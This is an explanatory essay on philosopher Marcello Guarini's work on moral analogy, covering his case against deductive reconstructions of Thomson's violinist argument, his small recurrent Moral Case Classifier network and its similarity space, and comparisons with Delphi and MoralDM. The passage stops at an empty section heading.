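# Marcello Guarini on moral analogy and similarity between cases in neural networks

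## What question about moral reasoning was Guarini trying to answer?

Marcello Guarini is a philosopher at the University of Windsor, in Ontario, who works on argument by analogy and the place of rules in moral thought. He trained small artificial neural networks to sort short descriptions of killing and letting die into permissible and impermissible acts, then examined the trained networks for clues about what makes one moral case similar to another. This work belongs to machine ethics, the study of machines that could respond to moral considerations or reason about them. In *Computational Neural Modeling and the Philosophy of Ethics* (2011), Guarini gives two reasons for going into the field. Some researchers want to build machines such as robots that care for the elderly, and need them to behave acceptably around people. Others want to use computer models to understand how people reason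 about ethics. In *Moral Case Classification and the Nonlocality of Reasons* (2013), Guarini calls the first motive practical and the second reflexive, and describes his own as reflexive.

### The violinist and the force principle

An argument by analogy in ethics or law usually starts from a case on which people agree (the source case) and draws a conclusion about one on which they disagree (the target case). Guarini's standard example comes from a 1971 article on abortion by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. You wake up in hospital to find that music lovers have kidnapped you and connected a famous violinist to your body so that your kidneys filter his blood. He will die if you disconnect yourself before a donor kidney becomes available, which should take about nine months. Many people think you may disconnect yourself. Thomson suggested that, if so, a woman may also end a pregnancy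 that results from rape, because there too one life has come to depend on another through force. She wanted the argument to hold even if the fetus is a person.

The two cases don't match perfectly. Some people say that walking away from the violinist is letting him die, whereas abortion is killing. Yet some who at first judge the cases differently change their minds about abortion after hearing Thomson's story. Guarini wants to know how the similarity between the cases leads them to do so, and he takes no side on whether they should.

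One answer is that the similarity works through a rule. The philosopher Bruce Waller defended this view in 2001, and Guarini (2004), in *A Defence of Non-deductive Reconstructions of Analogical Arguments*, set out to refute it. Waller's reconstruction has four steps:

1. Both parties accept a verdict on case *a*.
2. The most plausible reason for that verdict is a principle, *C*.
3. *C* implies a verdict on case *b*.
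4. Consistency therefore requires both parties to accept that verdict on *b*.

For the violinist, Guarini fills in *C* with the principle that nobody has an obligation to sustain a life that came to depend on them through force, which he calls the Force Principle. Moving from the verdict to the principle is a judgement of plausibility, but everything after that is deduction. Anyone who accepts the principle and still condemns abortion after rape has contradicted themselves. The account is attractive because it explains why a good analogy is hard to dismiss. It also explains similarity, since two cases are alike when the same rule covers both.

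### Why Guarini rejects the deductive account

Waller held that an analogy of this kind reminds people of a principle they already share. Guarini answers with an imaginary conversation. Jack opposes abortion except when the woman's life is in immediate danger. Jill asks about pregnancy from rape, and Jack says that the fetus's right to life outweighs the fact that its dependence came about through force. Jill then describes the violinist case, and Jack agrees that you may disconnect yourself. After they compare the cases, he changes his mind about abortion after rape and accepts the Force Principle. Jill cannot have reminded him of this principle, because he had rejected it earlier in the conversation.

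Guarini says he has seen this happen in class. He presents students with principles like this one before telling them about the violinist, and some who reject the principles change their view of abortion after rape once they hear the story. Some of these students then adopt a principle. The others endorse none, either because they are tired of the exercise or because they suspect that any rule they state will have exceptions. These are a teacher's recollections and he gives no counts, but the objection depends only on such people existing.

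Waller allowed that the Force Principle might emerge only after long reflection. Guarini replies, following the philosopher Trudy Govier, that the original argument then did not rest on it. A defender could also say that Jack already held the principle without being able to state it, much as a speaker follows rules of grammar. Guarini replies first that linguists can point to judgements that fit the hidden rule, while Jack's first judgement about rape went against the principle. His second reply is that even if Jack held the principle without noticing, it could not be a premise in the argument that persuaded him, because a claim he would sincerely deny cannot be his reason for believing anything. The second reply is stronger. Jack's first judgement is poor evidence that he lacked the principle, since he might have held it along with a stronger one about the right to life.

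The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw wrote about *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, in which a group of Black women sued the company over its hiring. General Motors had hired white women and Black men, so a complaint about sex alone or race alone would have failed. The court dismissed the suit because the statute named sex and race as grounds for a claim, but not the two in combination. Crenshaw pointed out that no court had used this ground to dismiss a "reverse discrimination" suit by white men, whose complaints also combine race and sex. The courts should have let both kinds of suit proceed or dismissed both, and their failure to do so is evidence of bias against Black women.

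Guarini imagines two readers of Crenshaw. Huey concludes that courts should dismiss every suit of this kind, and Dewey concludes that they should dismiss none. Both accept the analogy, but they do not agree on a verdict in either case or on a principle for deciding them, so Waller's first two steps do not apply. A deductivist could say that they share the rule that courts should treat all suits combining race and sex alike, but this rule is hardly more than a general statement of the conclusion of Crenshaw's comparison.

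Guarini thinks the more serious objection is that some analogies are stronger than others, while entailment has no degrees. His students find Crenshaw's comparison very powerful because they can see few differences that matter between the suits. The violinist case is less like pregnancy than the two suits are like each other. For instance, a conscious violinist would learn everything you did for nine months, and a fetus cannot invade anyone's privacy in that way. Or suppose that two prosecutors each cite one precedent, from equally senior and equally unanimous courts, but one precedent is very close to the case at hand and the other is only fairly close. On Waller's schema, each prosecutor infers a principle from a single precedent and deduces the conclusion from it. Because the steps are the same, the schema gives no basis for calling one argument stronger.

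Guarini (2016), in *Two-wise and Three-wise Similarity, and Non-deductive Analogical Arguments*, makes the point again with a series of violinist cases. In one, you must stay connected indefinitely; in the next, for nine months; and in the next, for nine months with the violinist unconscious throughout. Each case resembles pregnancy after rape more closely than the one before and supports a stronger argument, although all of them include the same fact about force.

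Deductivists can reply that the more the target differs from the source, the broader a principle must be to cover both, and that a single agreed verdict supports a broad principle less than a narrow one. Differences between the cases would then make step 2 more doubtful. Guarini's 2004 argument leaves out this possibility by assuming that precedents of equal standing support their principles equally well. In 2016 he accepts that premises can vary in how acceptable they are, and leaves reworked deductive schemas for a longer paper. The problem with the deductivists' reply is that they can't decide how broad the principle may safely be without deciding which differences between the cases matter, and the principle was meant to replace that comparison.

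At least one deductivist has since changed his view. David Botting had argued in several papers that all arguments reduce to deductive ones. Juthe (2020), in *A Defense of Analogy Inference as Sui generis*, reports that Botting came to accept that deduction cannot explain why further analogues or similarities strengthen an argument by analogy. Botting moved to an inductive account but did not accept that analogy is a distinct kind of inference.

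### A schema without a rule, and the puzzle it leaves

In place of Waller's four steps Guarini proposes a core of three lines, where *a* and *b* are cases and each *f* is a feature:

1. *a* has features *f*₁, *f*₂, …, *f*ₙ.
2. *b* has features *f*₁, *f*₂, …, *f*ₙ.
3. So *a* and *b* should receive the same treatment or classification with respect to *f*ₙ₊₁.

The last feature, *f*ₙ₊₁, is the respect in which the cases should be treated alike. In Crenshaw's argument, it is whether a suit may proceed. The shared features must be relevant, but they do not entail the conclusion, and an opponent can always point out a difference that weakens or defeats the inference. Counting features is not enough either, since one important difference may outweigh many similarities.

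Crenshaw's comparison needs only these three lines. For Thomson's, Guarini adds a fourth, that *a* is permissible in virtue of the shared features, and a fifth, that *b* is therefore permissible. Lines 3 and 4 together entail line 5, so he doesn't object to deduction as such. He denies that deduction takes anyone from the shared features to the claim that the cases belong together.

He calls such analogies classificatory, as opposed to predictive ones, such as inferring from rats fed saccharin how it affects people's health. Researchers can test that prediction with a trial on people, but no trial can show whether the cases of the violinist and the pregnant woman deserve the same verdict. The only way to assess that claim is to weigh the similarities between the cases against their differences.

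Waller could say that two cases are similar because the same principle covers both. Guarini has given up that answer and needs another, and the 2004 paper ends by listing the matter as work still to do. In 1996, the legal theorist Scott Brewer had already called people in this position "mystics", because they believe in the force of analogy but deny that any deduction lies behind it. Guarini quotes the charge at the start of *Moral Case Classification and the Nonlocality of Reasons*. He points out that researchers in artificial intelligence and law have long written programs that compare cases without deducing verdicts from exceptionless rules, and there is nothing mystical about those programs. But he accepts the need to explain what makes two cases similar if no strict rule links them.

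### Principles that decide and principles that weigh

To answer this question, Guarini turned to a wider dispute over whether moral thinking needs principles. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, Guarini (2010) describes the two sides as families of views. Generalists give principles, rules or standards (he uses the three words interchangeably) an important role in moral reasoning, and particularists play that role down. The dispute is about how moral reasoning works, so two people could agree on the morality of every war and every abortion and still be on opposite sides.

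Guarini distinguishes two kinds of moral principle, and what particularists are rejecting depends on which kind is meant. A total standard is an exceptionless rule that, together with the facts, deductively entails a verdict. If "killing is wrong" is a total standard and Jill killed Jack, then Jill acted wrongly. Further facts don't change that conclusion, so she acted wrongly even if she killed him to save her own life.

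Most people will want to amend the rule to forbid killing except in self-defence. But someone might kill an attacker with far more force than the danger called for, so that exception needs a limit too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* uses this example to explain why particularists doubt that the amendments will ever end.

A contributory standard is less strict. Under it, a feature counts for or against the permissibility of an action, but other features may outweigh it. Read this way, "killing is wrong" means that killing counts towards impermissibility. Self-defence counts towards permissibility, and if it weighs more, Jill acted permissibly on balance, though the killing still counted against what she did. Guarini uses a weak version, in which a feature always counts in the same direction but may carry more weight in one case than in another. Jack's first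 answer to Jill already treated features as contributory, since he said only that the right to life outweighed the use of force, not that the use of force was irrelevant.

The Force Principle in Waller's reconstruction is a total standard, so someone can reject it and still keep contributory standards. W. D. Ross held roughly this position in 1930. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) describes him as a generalist about the considerations that bear on an action and a particularist about what one ought to do overall. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, also rejects contributory standards, because he holds that a feature that counts against one action may count in favour of another. He still thinks moral questions have right answers, and that people can find them without principles of any kind.

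### How could a particularist learn right from wrong?

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith thought that Dancy's position made moral learning impossible to explain. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), they start from the way our moral judgments change as we learn more facts. You hear that someone broke a promise and judge the act wrong. Then you learn that breaking it saved a life, and you judge it right. When you learn that many more people died as a result, you judge it wrong again.

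People handle such changes competently, even with actions they have never met before. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the argument that Jackson, Pettit and Smith build on this competence. The number of possible right actions is unlimited, so nobody can learn the word "right" by encountering them all. A learner must therefore recognize something that right actions have in common. But a statement of what they have in common would be a moral principle, and particularism would then be false.

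Dancy (1999), in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?*, replied that the inference is unsound. One of his reasons comes from the psychology of concepts. People learn the word "bird" from typical features such as flying and having feathers, and they apply it to penguins, which do not fly, because penguins have enough of the other features. Perhaps people learn "right" in the same way, with no single feature common to every right action. Dancy also suggested that artificial neural networks might show how such learning could work, and Guarini took up this suggestion.

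An artificial neural network is a program made of simple units, each of which holds a number called its activation. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. To find a unit's activation, the program multiplies each incoming activation by the weight on its connection, adds the results and applies a fixed mathematical function to the total. Input units receive a description of a case, and an output unit gives the answer. The units in between are called hidden units, and nobody decides in advance what each will represent.

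Every input to the network must be a vector, an ordered list of numbers. One list might stand for "Jill" and another for "kills". The activations of the hidden units, listed in order, form another vector, which is the network's internal representation of the case. To train the network, the trainer gives it examples for which the trainer already has an answer. When an output is wrong, a training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and it repeats this many times. After training, what the network has learned is stored in the weights, and the program contains no explicit rule about killing.

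Guarini (2013), in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, turns Dancy's remark into the hypothesis that a network might generalise from cases it has learned to new ones, and might do so without using any general principles. A network does follow rules, such as its training algorithm and the equation for its activations, but Guarini notes that neither of these has any moral content. He built a network called the Moral Case Classifier to investigate the harder question of whether a trained network contains moral standards in some less obvious form, spread across its weights.

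## How does Guarini's network learn to judge moral cases?

Guarini's Moral Case Classifier (MCC) is a very small network of 57 units: 8 input units, 24 hidden units, 24 context units and one output unit. Guarini could not get it to train reliably with fewer than 24 hidden units. The MCC is a simple recurrent network, a design that the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman described in 1990 as a way of handling sequences, such as the words of a sentence.

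### From a description to a verdict

Every case concerns two people, Jack and Jill. One of them either kills the other or allows the other to die, and the description may also give motives, consequences or both. Guarini used six motives, including self-defence, revenge and making money, and eight consequences, such as saving many innocent lives. The two people and two actions bring the vocabulary to 18 phrases. Each phrase has its own vector of eight numbers, one for each input unit. The vectors serve as labels, so the network has to learn what to associate with "kills" from the verdicts in its training.

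The network receives a case one phrase at a time. By the time "in self-defence" arrives, the input units no longer hold anything about who did what to whom, and the context units are there to make up for this. After each phrase, the program copies the activations of the hidden units into the context units. When the next phrase arrives, the hidden units receive both the new phrase and the stored copy. Guarini compares the context units to a working memory. One of his sample cases goes in as follows:

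| Step | Phrase that enters | What the context units carry forward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jill | nothing yet |
| 2 | kills | Jill |
| 3 | Jack | Jill kills |
| 4 | in self-defence | Jill kills Jack |
| 5 | to defend the innocent | Jill kills Jack in self-defence |
| 6 | the lives of many innocents are saved | everything up to step 5 |

In the usual notation for simple recurrent networks, the update at step *t* is:

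*h*ₜ = *f*(*W x*ₜ + *U h*ₜ₋₁)

Here *x*ₜ is the vector for the current phrase and *h*ₜ is the list of hidden activations after that phrase. The context units supply *h*ₜ₋₁, the list from one phrase earlier. *W* holds the weights on the connections from the input units, *U* holds the weights on those from the context units, and *f* is the fixed activation function. If the context units start at zero, the first three steps give:

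*h*₃ = *f*(*W x*(Jack) + *U f*(*W x*(kills) + *U f*(*W x*(Jill))))

"Jill" still affects the result at step 3, but only after two more rounds of weighting. This lets the network represent "Jill kills Jack" and "Jack kills Jill" differently, even though they contain the same three phrases. After the last phrase, the 24 hidden activations represent the whole case. The output unit applies its own weights to them and produces a single number. The target for this number is 1 if the act is permissible and −1 if it is impermissible.

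### Training on whole cases and on parts of cases

In his 2013 simulations, Guarini trained the network on 59 cases and kept another 267 for testing. He also decided which answers counted as correct. "Jill kills Jack to make money" has a target of −1, as does "Jack allows Jill to die out of revenge", while the case in the table has a target of 1. For the cases that interested him most, he copied the opinions of people who accept Thomson's verdict on the violinist but condemn abortion after rape. He set the targets so that allowing someone to die is permissible if it brings freedom from an imposed burden, but killing someone with the same result is impermissible.

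The network therefore learns one set of opinions, and its score measures agreement with the person who set the targets. This problem is common throughout machine ethics. Tolmeijer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, surveyed the systems researchers had built and found no benchmarks for checking them and no consensus on the correct outputs. The problem matters less for Guarini, who wants to know how someone's moral opinions might fit together, whether or not they are right.

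Guarini tried two ways of training the network. In straight training, the target stays at zero until the network has received the whole case. In subcase training, the network has to classify the case as it unfolds. For example, in "Jill kills Jack to make money; the lives of many innocents are saved", the words up to "money" already describe something that can be judged, so subcase training can supply a target for them before the network receives the consequence.

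Subcase training worked far better than straight training. Guarini had compared the two methods in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* and *Computational Neural Modeling and the Philosophy of Ethics*. Some networks that could not learn their cases by straight training learned them by subcases, and where both methods worked, subcase training was always faster. A likely reason is that when feedback comes only at the end of a case, the training algorithm has to determine which of several phrases caused the error. When feedback comes along the way, the latest phrase is the most likely cause.

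Subcase training also resembles the way judgements shift in Jackson, Pettit and Smith's example of the broken promise. But it gives the network more help than one would expect from the figure of 59 cases. The trainer supplies the verdict on each whole case and also shows how the verdict should change as features are added, which comes close to teaching the network what individual features do.

### How far the network generalises

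Guarini gives no overall accuracy for the 267 testing cases in *Moral Case Classification and the Nonlocality of Reasons*, but he does report results for the cases modelled on the violinist and on abortion. The training set had four cases that combined killing with freedom from an imposed burden, and four that combined allowing to die with the same freedom. The testing set had 33 of each kind. The network classified all the killings as impermissible and all the cases of allowing to die as permissible. It also classified "Jack kills Jill" as impermissible, although every training case had included at least one motive or consequence.

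So the network did more than memorise its training cases. But the new cases were mostly new combinations of familiar phrases. If every combination of motives and consequences were allowed, the 18 phrases would yield about 65,000 different descriptions, of which Guarini used 326. Generalising from a few dozen descriptions to a few hundred is a respectable result for 57 units, but it is much less than Jackson, Pettit and Smith had in mind when they asked how people judge actions unlike any they have met before. The vocabulary has no phrase for breaking a promise or telling a lie, so the network cannot take a case about either as input.

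### Why changing a verdict is harder

Guarini calls a change of verdict "reclassification", as when Jack changed his after Jill told him about the violinist. In *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases* (2006), he used simple recurrent networks to explore Dancy's suggestion about moral learning. He concluded that networks might manage nontrivial classification, but that reclassification was "more problematic".

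One way to test a verdict is to use contrast cases, which are alike in every respect but one. In the MCC's vocabulary, the violinist case and the abortion case can form such a pair:

- Jill allows Jack to die; freedom from an imposed burden results.
- Jill kills Jack; freedom from an imposed burden results.

Someone who accepts the first case and condemns the second can ask whether the difference between killing and allowing to die is enough to justify the different verdicts. If they decide it isn't, they have a reason to change one of them. Answering the question comes close to stating a contributory standard about killing. Guarini considered the contrast-case method in 2005 and concluded that particularists may underestimate the importance of some kinds of moral principle.

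The MCC cannot make the comparison. It takes one case at a time, and its context units carry forward only the earlier phrases of that case, so it never has two complete cases available together. Its weights are also fixed after training. To change its verdict on the abortion case, Guarini would have to set a new target and retrain it, and he would then be the one reclassifying the case. Retraining might also change its other verdicts, because all the cases share the same weights.

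Some programs compare cases directly. One is Truth-Teller, a 1994 program by Kevin Ashley and Bruce McLaren. Tolmeijer and colleagues class only Truth-Teller and Guarini's 2006 work as purely particularist in their survey. Truth-Teller lists the relevant similarities and differences between situations in which someone must decide whether to tell the truth. It can do this because its designers wrote the comparison rules and represented the reasons explicitly. The MCC learns from examples without such rules, but it cannot make the comparison.

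Guarini accepts that the MCC does only quick, unreflective classification. He suggests that a separate, higher-level process could use the activations of its hidden units to determine how cases are related. That process might detect that the verdicts on two similar cases conflict, and it could feed its conclusions back to the classifier. This larger system is only a sketch, and the MCC covers only the part that sorts cases. Jack's change of mind, which Guarini originally wanted to understand, would take place in the higher-level process.

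### The order of the facts

A network that takes in phrases one at a time may give a different answer if the phrases come in a different order. This is because, in the formula for *h*₃, the activation function and the weights *U* act on earlier phrases more often than on later ones.

People also show such differences, which psychologists call order effects. Many people judge an act they would otherwise find acceptable less favourably if they have just read about someone who pushes a man in front of a runaway trolley to save others. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2012 that the order of cases affects even professional philosophers' judgments. Order effects seem plainly a defect, since the order doesn't change the facts of any case.

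Guarini and Benko (2016), in *Order Effects, Moral Cognition, and Intelligence*, agree that some order effects are failures of intelligence, but propose that the mechanisms behind them may also be useful. They compared two networks that classify moral situations, only one of which was subject to order effects. That network had an advantage in learning and tolerated noise in its input better.

If they are right, a designer who removes every order effect from a system may make it worse at learning. Comparing two networks gives only limited evidence for this, because other differences between them may explain the advantage. It is also uncertain whether the finding applies to people, because in the trolley example one case affects the judgement of the next, whereas a network like the MCC can be affected by the order of phrases within a single case.

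### Who chooses the features?

The main limit of the MCC is that Guarini supplies the features by hand. He decides which facts to include in each case's description and how to label them. For example, the input includes people's motives, but a real observer usually has to infer whether someone acted in self-defence or out of revenge.

Some of the labels also settle disputed questions before the network begins. In one case, Jill is a pregnant woman, Jack is the fetus, and the description begins "Jill kills Jack to obtain freedom from imposed burden". People who argue about Thomson's analogy may disagree about whether a particular abortion is a killing or a withdrawal of support, and about whether a pregnancy is a burden in the same sense as the violinist. Tolmeijer and colleagues raise the practical side of this problem when they call for systems that process their input automatically, so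 that nobody has to encode each variable as a vector.

Guarini gives a harder example, in which Jack rapes Jill and Huey enslaves Dewey. The two descriptions share no features, yet many people would say the acts are alike because each violates the victim's autonomy, the ability to live a self-directed life. The word "autonomy" appears in neither description, so a network that relies on the stated features has no basis for connecting them in this way.

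Guarini proposes a second system, a "supplemental information extractor", which would infer the missing features and add them to the description before the MCC receives it. This could work fairly simply if the MCC had already trained on cases that mention autonomy, but otherwise the added phrase would be useless.

Guarini could then redescribe all the relevant training cases and retrain the network, but he doubts that people learn this way. Someone who grasps the idea of autonomy may suddenly see rape and slavery as more alike, without reviewing every case they have ever judged. He therefore considers giving the trained network a few more cases that mention autonomy. The extractor would also have to learn the concept, so that it could find violations of autonomy in both old and new cases. He says only that this "might" work quickly enough, and warns that it is very uncertain.

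Guarini calls the proposal sketchy and too simple. It assumes that people learn about situations from descriptions, when they often see or hear what is going on. It also assumes that information passes only from the extractor to the classifier. But someone's view that an act is wrong may influence whether they think it violates autonomy, in which case the two systems would have to affect each other.

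Guarini's division of labour also leaves much of the problem of moral learning to the extractor, which he does not model. To recognise that slavery violates autonomy, the extractor would need a good deal of moral understanding, perhaps more than the classifier needs once it has the label.

### Networks that read ordinary text

Later networks took sentences as input, so nobody had to list the features of each case. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), Jiang, Hwang and colleagues introduced Delphi, a system of deep neural networks trained on ethical judgements about everyday situations. It learned that "helping a friend" is generally good and that "helping a friend spread fake news" is not. The added words reverse the verdict, much as an added motive or consequence can in the MCC.

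Jiang and colleagues found that Delphi generalised well to new situations. Ready-made language models of the time did badly without this training, and their judgements showed unjust biases. Delphi's makers acknowledged that it had faults too, but it removed the need to code every case by hand.

Working from ordinary text adds the risk that a network will respond to features of the wording that have nothing to do with the morality of the act. A 2024 test measured this with Moral Stories, a collection of short narratives that Emelin and colleagues published in 2021. The test used contrast sets, which extend the idea behind contrast cases to whole batches of examples, with small, deliberate edits to each. Edits of a few words cut a classifier's accuracy from 99.8% to as low as 51%, about the same as guessing between two answers. Wording that implied a situation already fitted one of the labels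 reduced accuracy to 77%.

These figures come from one classifier and one collection of stories, so they are a poor guide to the far more capable language models of 2026. But they show that a classifier can score almost perfectly on ordinary test cases and still depend on phrasing. The MCC avoids this weakness only because a person has already read the situation and decided that "kills" is the right word. The network then receives the same vector for "kills" in every case, however a witness might have described the act.

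## How can distance in a network measure moral similarity?

Guarini treats the 24 hidden activations that represent a case as coordinates. Just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper and three fix a point in a room, these 24 fix a point in a 24-dimensional space, called the network's state space. Distance there is calculated with the same arithmetic as in two or three dimensions. Each of the 326 training and testing cases is a point in this space, and Guarini proposes to read it as a similarity space, in which nearer cases are more alike.

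Guarini credits the general approach to the philosopher Paul Churchland, who had long argued that trained networks sort things by dividing up a space of this kind. In *Rules*, Churchland applies the idea to morality. A child who sees a classmate slip a banana out of someone else's lunch bag recognises a theft at once. On Churchland's account, the child's brain matches the scene to a prototype, a typical pattern of activity built up by earlier experience, rather than consulting a rule.

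Guarini gave the MCC verdicts on its training cases, but no information about which cases were alike. The similarity space is a by-product of learning to classify, and he says we get it "for free". He sees a parallel with children, who notice similarities although adults don't tell them in any detail which things are alike. The verdicts still shape the space, so the same cases would probably have ended up in different places if Guarini had trained the network on someone else's moral opinions.

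### Finding the main directions

No single hidden unit stands for anything obvious, so the original 24 axes are hard to interpret. Principal component analysis replaces them with 24 new axes, called components. The first component runs in the direction along which the cases vary most. Each later component runs at right angles to the earlier ones, in the direction of the greatest remaining variation. If the points formed a cigar-shaped cloud, the first component would run along its length. The procedure rotates the axes and leaves the straight-line distances between cases unchanged.

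In the MCC's space, every impermissible case lies to the right of zero on the first component, and every permissible case lies to the left. This separation is expected, since Guarini trained the network to make that distinction. The order of the cases along the axis is more informative. Killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocents tend to move a case to the right, while self-defence, relief of extreme suffering and freedom from an imposed burden tend to move it to the left. To show more than three components at once, Guarini drew each case as a cone whose position, size, tilt and colours represent the first 14 components.

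A similar axis can appear in a network not trained on moral verdicts. *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021) applied the same analysis to BERT, a language model trained on ordinary text. The researchers phrased actions as questions and analyzed BERT's vectors for those questions. The first component accounted for about 26% of the variation, and they interpreted it as a "moral direction" running between what one should and shouldn't do. The result depends partly on which actions they chose, because the analysis finds whatever difference is largest in the sample.

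### Measuring the distance to a group

Guarini wanted to know whether a given case lies closer to the permissible cases or to the impermissible ones. The simplest method is to measure the straight-line distance from the case to the mean of each group, but this ignores the shape of the groups. A point halfway between the means of a long cluster and a small, tight one is equally far from both means, yet it may fall well within the range of the long cluster and far outside the tight one.

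Guarini therefore used a measure devised by the statistician Prasanta Chandra Mahalanobis:

*D*(*x*) = √[(*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)]

Here *x* is the vector for the case and *μ* is the mean of the cluster. *Σ* is the cluster's covariance matrix, a table of how much its members vary along each axis and how variation on one axis relates to variation on another. Multiplying by the inverse, *Σ*⁻¹, gives differences less weight in directions where the cluster is wide and more where it is narrow. The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row so that the multiplication works. With only one axis, the Mahalanobis distance reduces to |*x* − *μ*| / *σ*, the number of standard deviations (*σ*) between the case and the mean.

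### A killing that lies near the permissible cases

The most interesting result concerns a case Guarini labels C, in which Jill kills Jack to free herself from an imposed burden and so avoids nine months in bed and an invasion of her privacy. Jack stands for the fetus in a very difficult pregnancy after rape. The network classifies C as impermissible, as Guarini trained it to, and C also falls on the impermissible side of the first component. Yet by Mahalanobis distance, C is closer to the mean of the permissible cases than to the mean of the impermissible ones.

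C is at a distance of about 6 from the permissible mean. If Guarini calculated this distance over all 24 dimensions, the members of a cluster would typically be about 5 (the square root of 24) from their own mean, so C is not far outside the permissible group. On the plot of distances from the impermissible mean, C appears at the far edge.

Guarini explains this by distinguishing two sets of weights in the network. The weights leading into the hidden units determine where a case lies in the space, and the weights from the hidden units to the output determine the verdict. Many training cases that mention freedom from a burden, from being bedridden or from an invasion of privacy were permissible, so these features pull C towards the permissible cases. Guarini infers that they count for more than the killing in the first set of weights and for less in the second.

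He uses this mismatch to explain how the violinist story changes some people's minds. Someone may condemn abortion after rape but unconsciously group it with acts they permit. The story makes them notice the similarity. They can't say exactly where it comes from, but they now see that they have given similar cases opposite verdicts, and some people respond by changing one of the verdicts. Guarini suggests that such mismatches may help explain who is open to persuasion and at what point in an argument.

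The explanation fits Jack's change of mind well, since he rejected the Force Principle until he heard the story. But Guarini measured how far C lies from two groups of cases, whereas Thomson's argument compares abortion with one case. C could be close to the permissible group as a whole without being especially close to the violinist case.

The mismatch can also arise more simply. In an invented example, cases lie along a single axis, and the network labels every case above 0 impermissible. The case to be measured lies at 1.

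| | Permissible cases | Impermissible cases |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −4 | 4 |
| Spread (standard deviation) | 4 | 1 |
| Ordinary distance from the case at 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Mahalanobis distance from the case at 1 | 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25 | 3 ÷ 1 = 3 |

The case is impermissible and is nearer the impermissible cases in ordinary distance, but it is nearer the permissible ones in Mahalanobis distance, only because they are more spread out. This happens without a second set of weights changing the importance of killing or of anything else. C's position may also be due to the difference in spread, in which case it is weak evidence for Guarini's account of the weights. He could check this by measuring C's ordinary distance from each mean, or by using one covariance matrix for both groups. If C were still nearer the permissible cases, the difference in spread could not be the reason.

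Guarini says he has "no essential commitment" to Mahalanobis distance. He chose it because it doesn't require the cases to follow a normal distribution, and he knew of no empirical work on which measure best fits people's judgements of moral similarity. The general idea that similarity is a kind of distance doesn't depend on this choice. But his explanation of the violinist argument requires C to be nearer the permissible cases on whatever measure matches people's sense of likeness.

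Researchers have since compared distances in language models with human judgements. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) tested 23 models on ten moral categories (five virtues and their opposing vices). One test was whether the models preserved people's judgements of which examples are more typical of a category. The best correlations averaged 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and none was above 0.55. The match was closer for vices than for virtues. Distances in a network can therefore partly reflect people's moral judgements, but it would be unsafe to assume that two cases close together in a network would seem very similar to a person.

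### What a single number leaves out

In 2005 the psychologists Arthur Markman and Dedre Gentner objected that an overall distance does not show in what ways two things are alike. Gentner and Markman (1997) had argued that people judge similarity much as they understand analogies, by matching the structure of one thing to that of the other. Bach, in *Analogical Cognition*, illustrates this with the sentences "Salmon eat minnows" and "Humans eat salmon". People match the salmon in the first sentence with the humans in the second because both do the eating, even though salmon appear in both sentences.

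Thomson's analogy works this way too. You correspond to the pregnant woman, the violinist to the fetus, and the kidnappers to the rapist. The cases share a relation in which one party forces another to keep a third alive. The MCC's input has no third party and compresses the whole arrangement into the phrase "imposed burden", so the network doesn't have to work out who corresponds to whom.

Guarini replies that particular likenesses show up on particular components of the state space, which one can examine as well as the overall distance. Among the permissible cases, for example, those involving freedom from an imposed burden score high on the fifth component. But so do those involving self-defence, relief of extreme suffering, or the saving of many innocent lives. One therefore can't determine from a high score on that component alone which of these features two cases share. One would have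 to look at the descriptions or combine several components to find out.

Guarini accepts that the MCC does not handle relations between relations, such as one event causing another. He thinks a recurrent network might learn them, perhaps by forming subspaces within subspaces, but he has not built one that does.

### A program that matches structure

MoralDM follows the approach that Gentner's work recommends. Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, who describe the program in *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* (2008), built it to reproduce the answers people give to moral dilemmas in psychology experiments. The program turns a simplified English description into logical statements about who does what and what causes what. It then aligns these statements with those for dilemmas it has already solved, favouring matches between connected relations over matches between isolated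 features.

In one dilemma, a food convoy is on its way to a refugee camp. Diverting it to another camp would save 1,000 people, but 100 would die in the first. Most people in the experiment would not divert it. In another dilemma, moving road-safety funds to a different area would save 200 lives a year there but lose 50 where the funds are spent now. The dilemmas share few surface details, but in both, intervening would save a larger group and sacrifice a smaller one. MoralDM can match the choices in the first dilemma to those in the second and apply the same decision to do nothing.

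The program also has a set of explicit rules, which take priority if they conflict with the analogy. Together, the two methods matched people's answers on all 8 dilemmas in one test and 11 of 12 in another. Analogy alone matched 5 of the 8 and 11 of the 12. As Dehghani and colleagues increased the number of solved dilemmas from one to seven, analogy gave more correct answers. The share of wrong answers also rose, from 18% to 25%, but that change was small enough to be due to chance.

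Blass and Forbus (2015), in *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, gave an extended version of MoralDM a harder test, with eight dilemmas in four confusing pairs. In one pair, a bomb is about to kill nine people in a restaurant. You can save them in the first case by throwing the bomb onto the patio, where it will kill one person, and in the second by throwing one person onto the bomb. Both cases trade one life for nine and their descriptions are very similar, but people generally accept throwing the bomb and reject throwing the person. Anyone who judged by surface similarity would treat each case as the best guide to the other and get both wrong.

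The new version merged similar solved cases into generalisations, which kept what the cases had in common and gave less weight to details such as bombs and trolleys. This worked as well as comparing a new dilemma with every stored case. With seven stored cases, the program answered all eight dilemmas correctly. However, a consistency check left it with either the right answer or none, so it could not give a wrong answer in this test. It also had rules for deciding whether a harm was a means or a side effect, and each stored solution came with a justification. Blass and Forbus call their results preliminary.

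Unlike the MCC, MoralDM can show which parts of two cases correspond. But MoralDM's designers had to supply much of the relevant structure, whereas the MCC formed its similarity space from labelled examples. MoralDM's scores also measure agreement with the majority of people in experiments, rather than with one person's verdicts.

### Why the direction of an analogy matters

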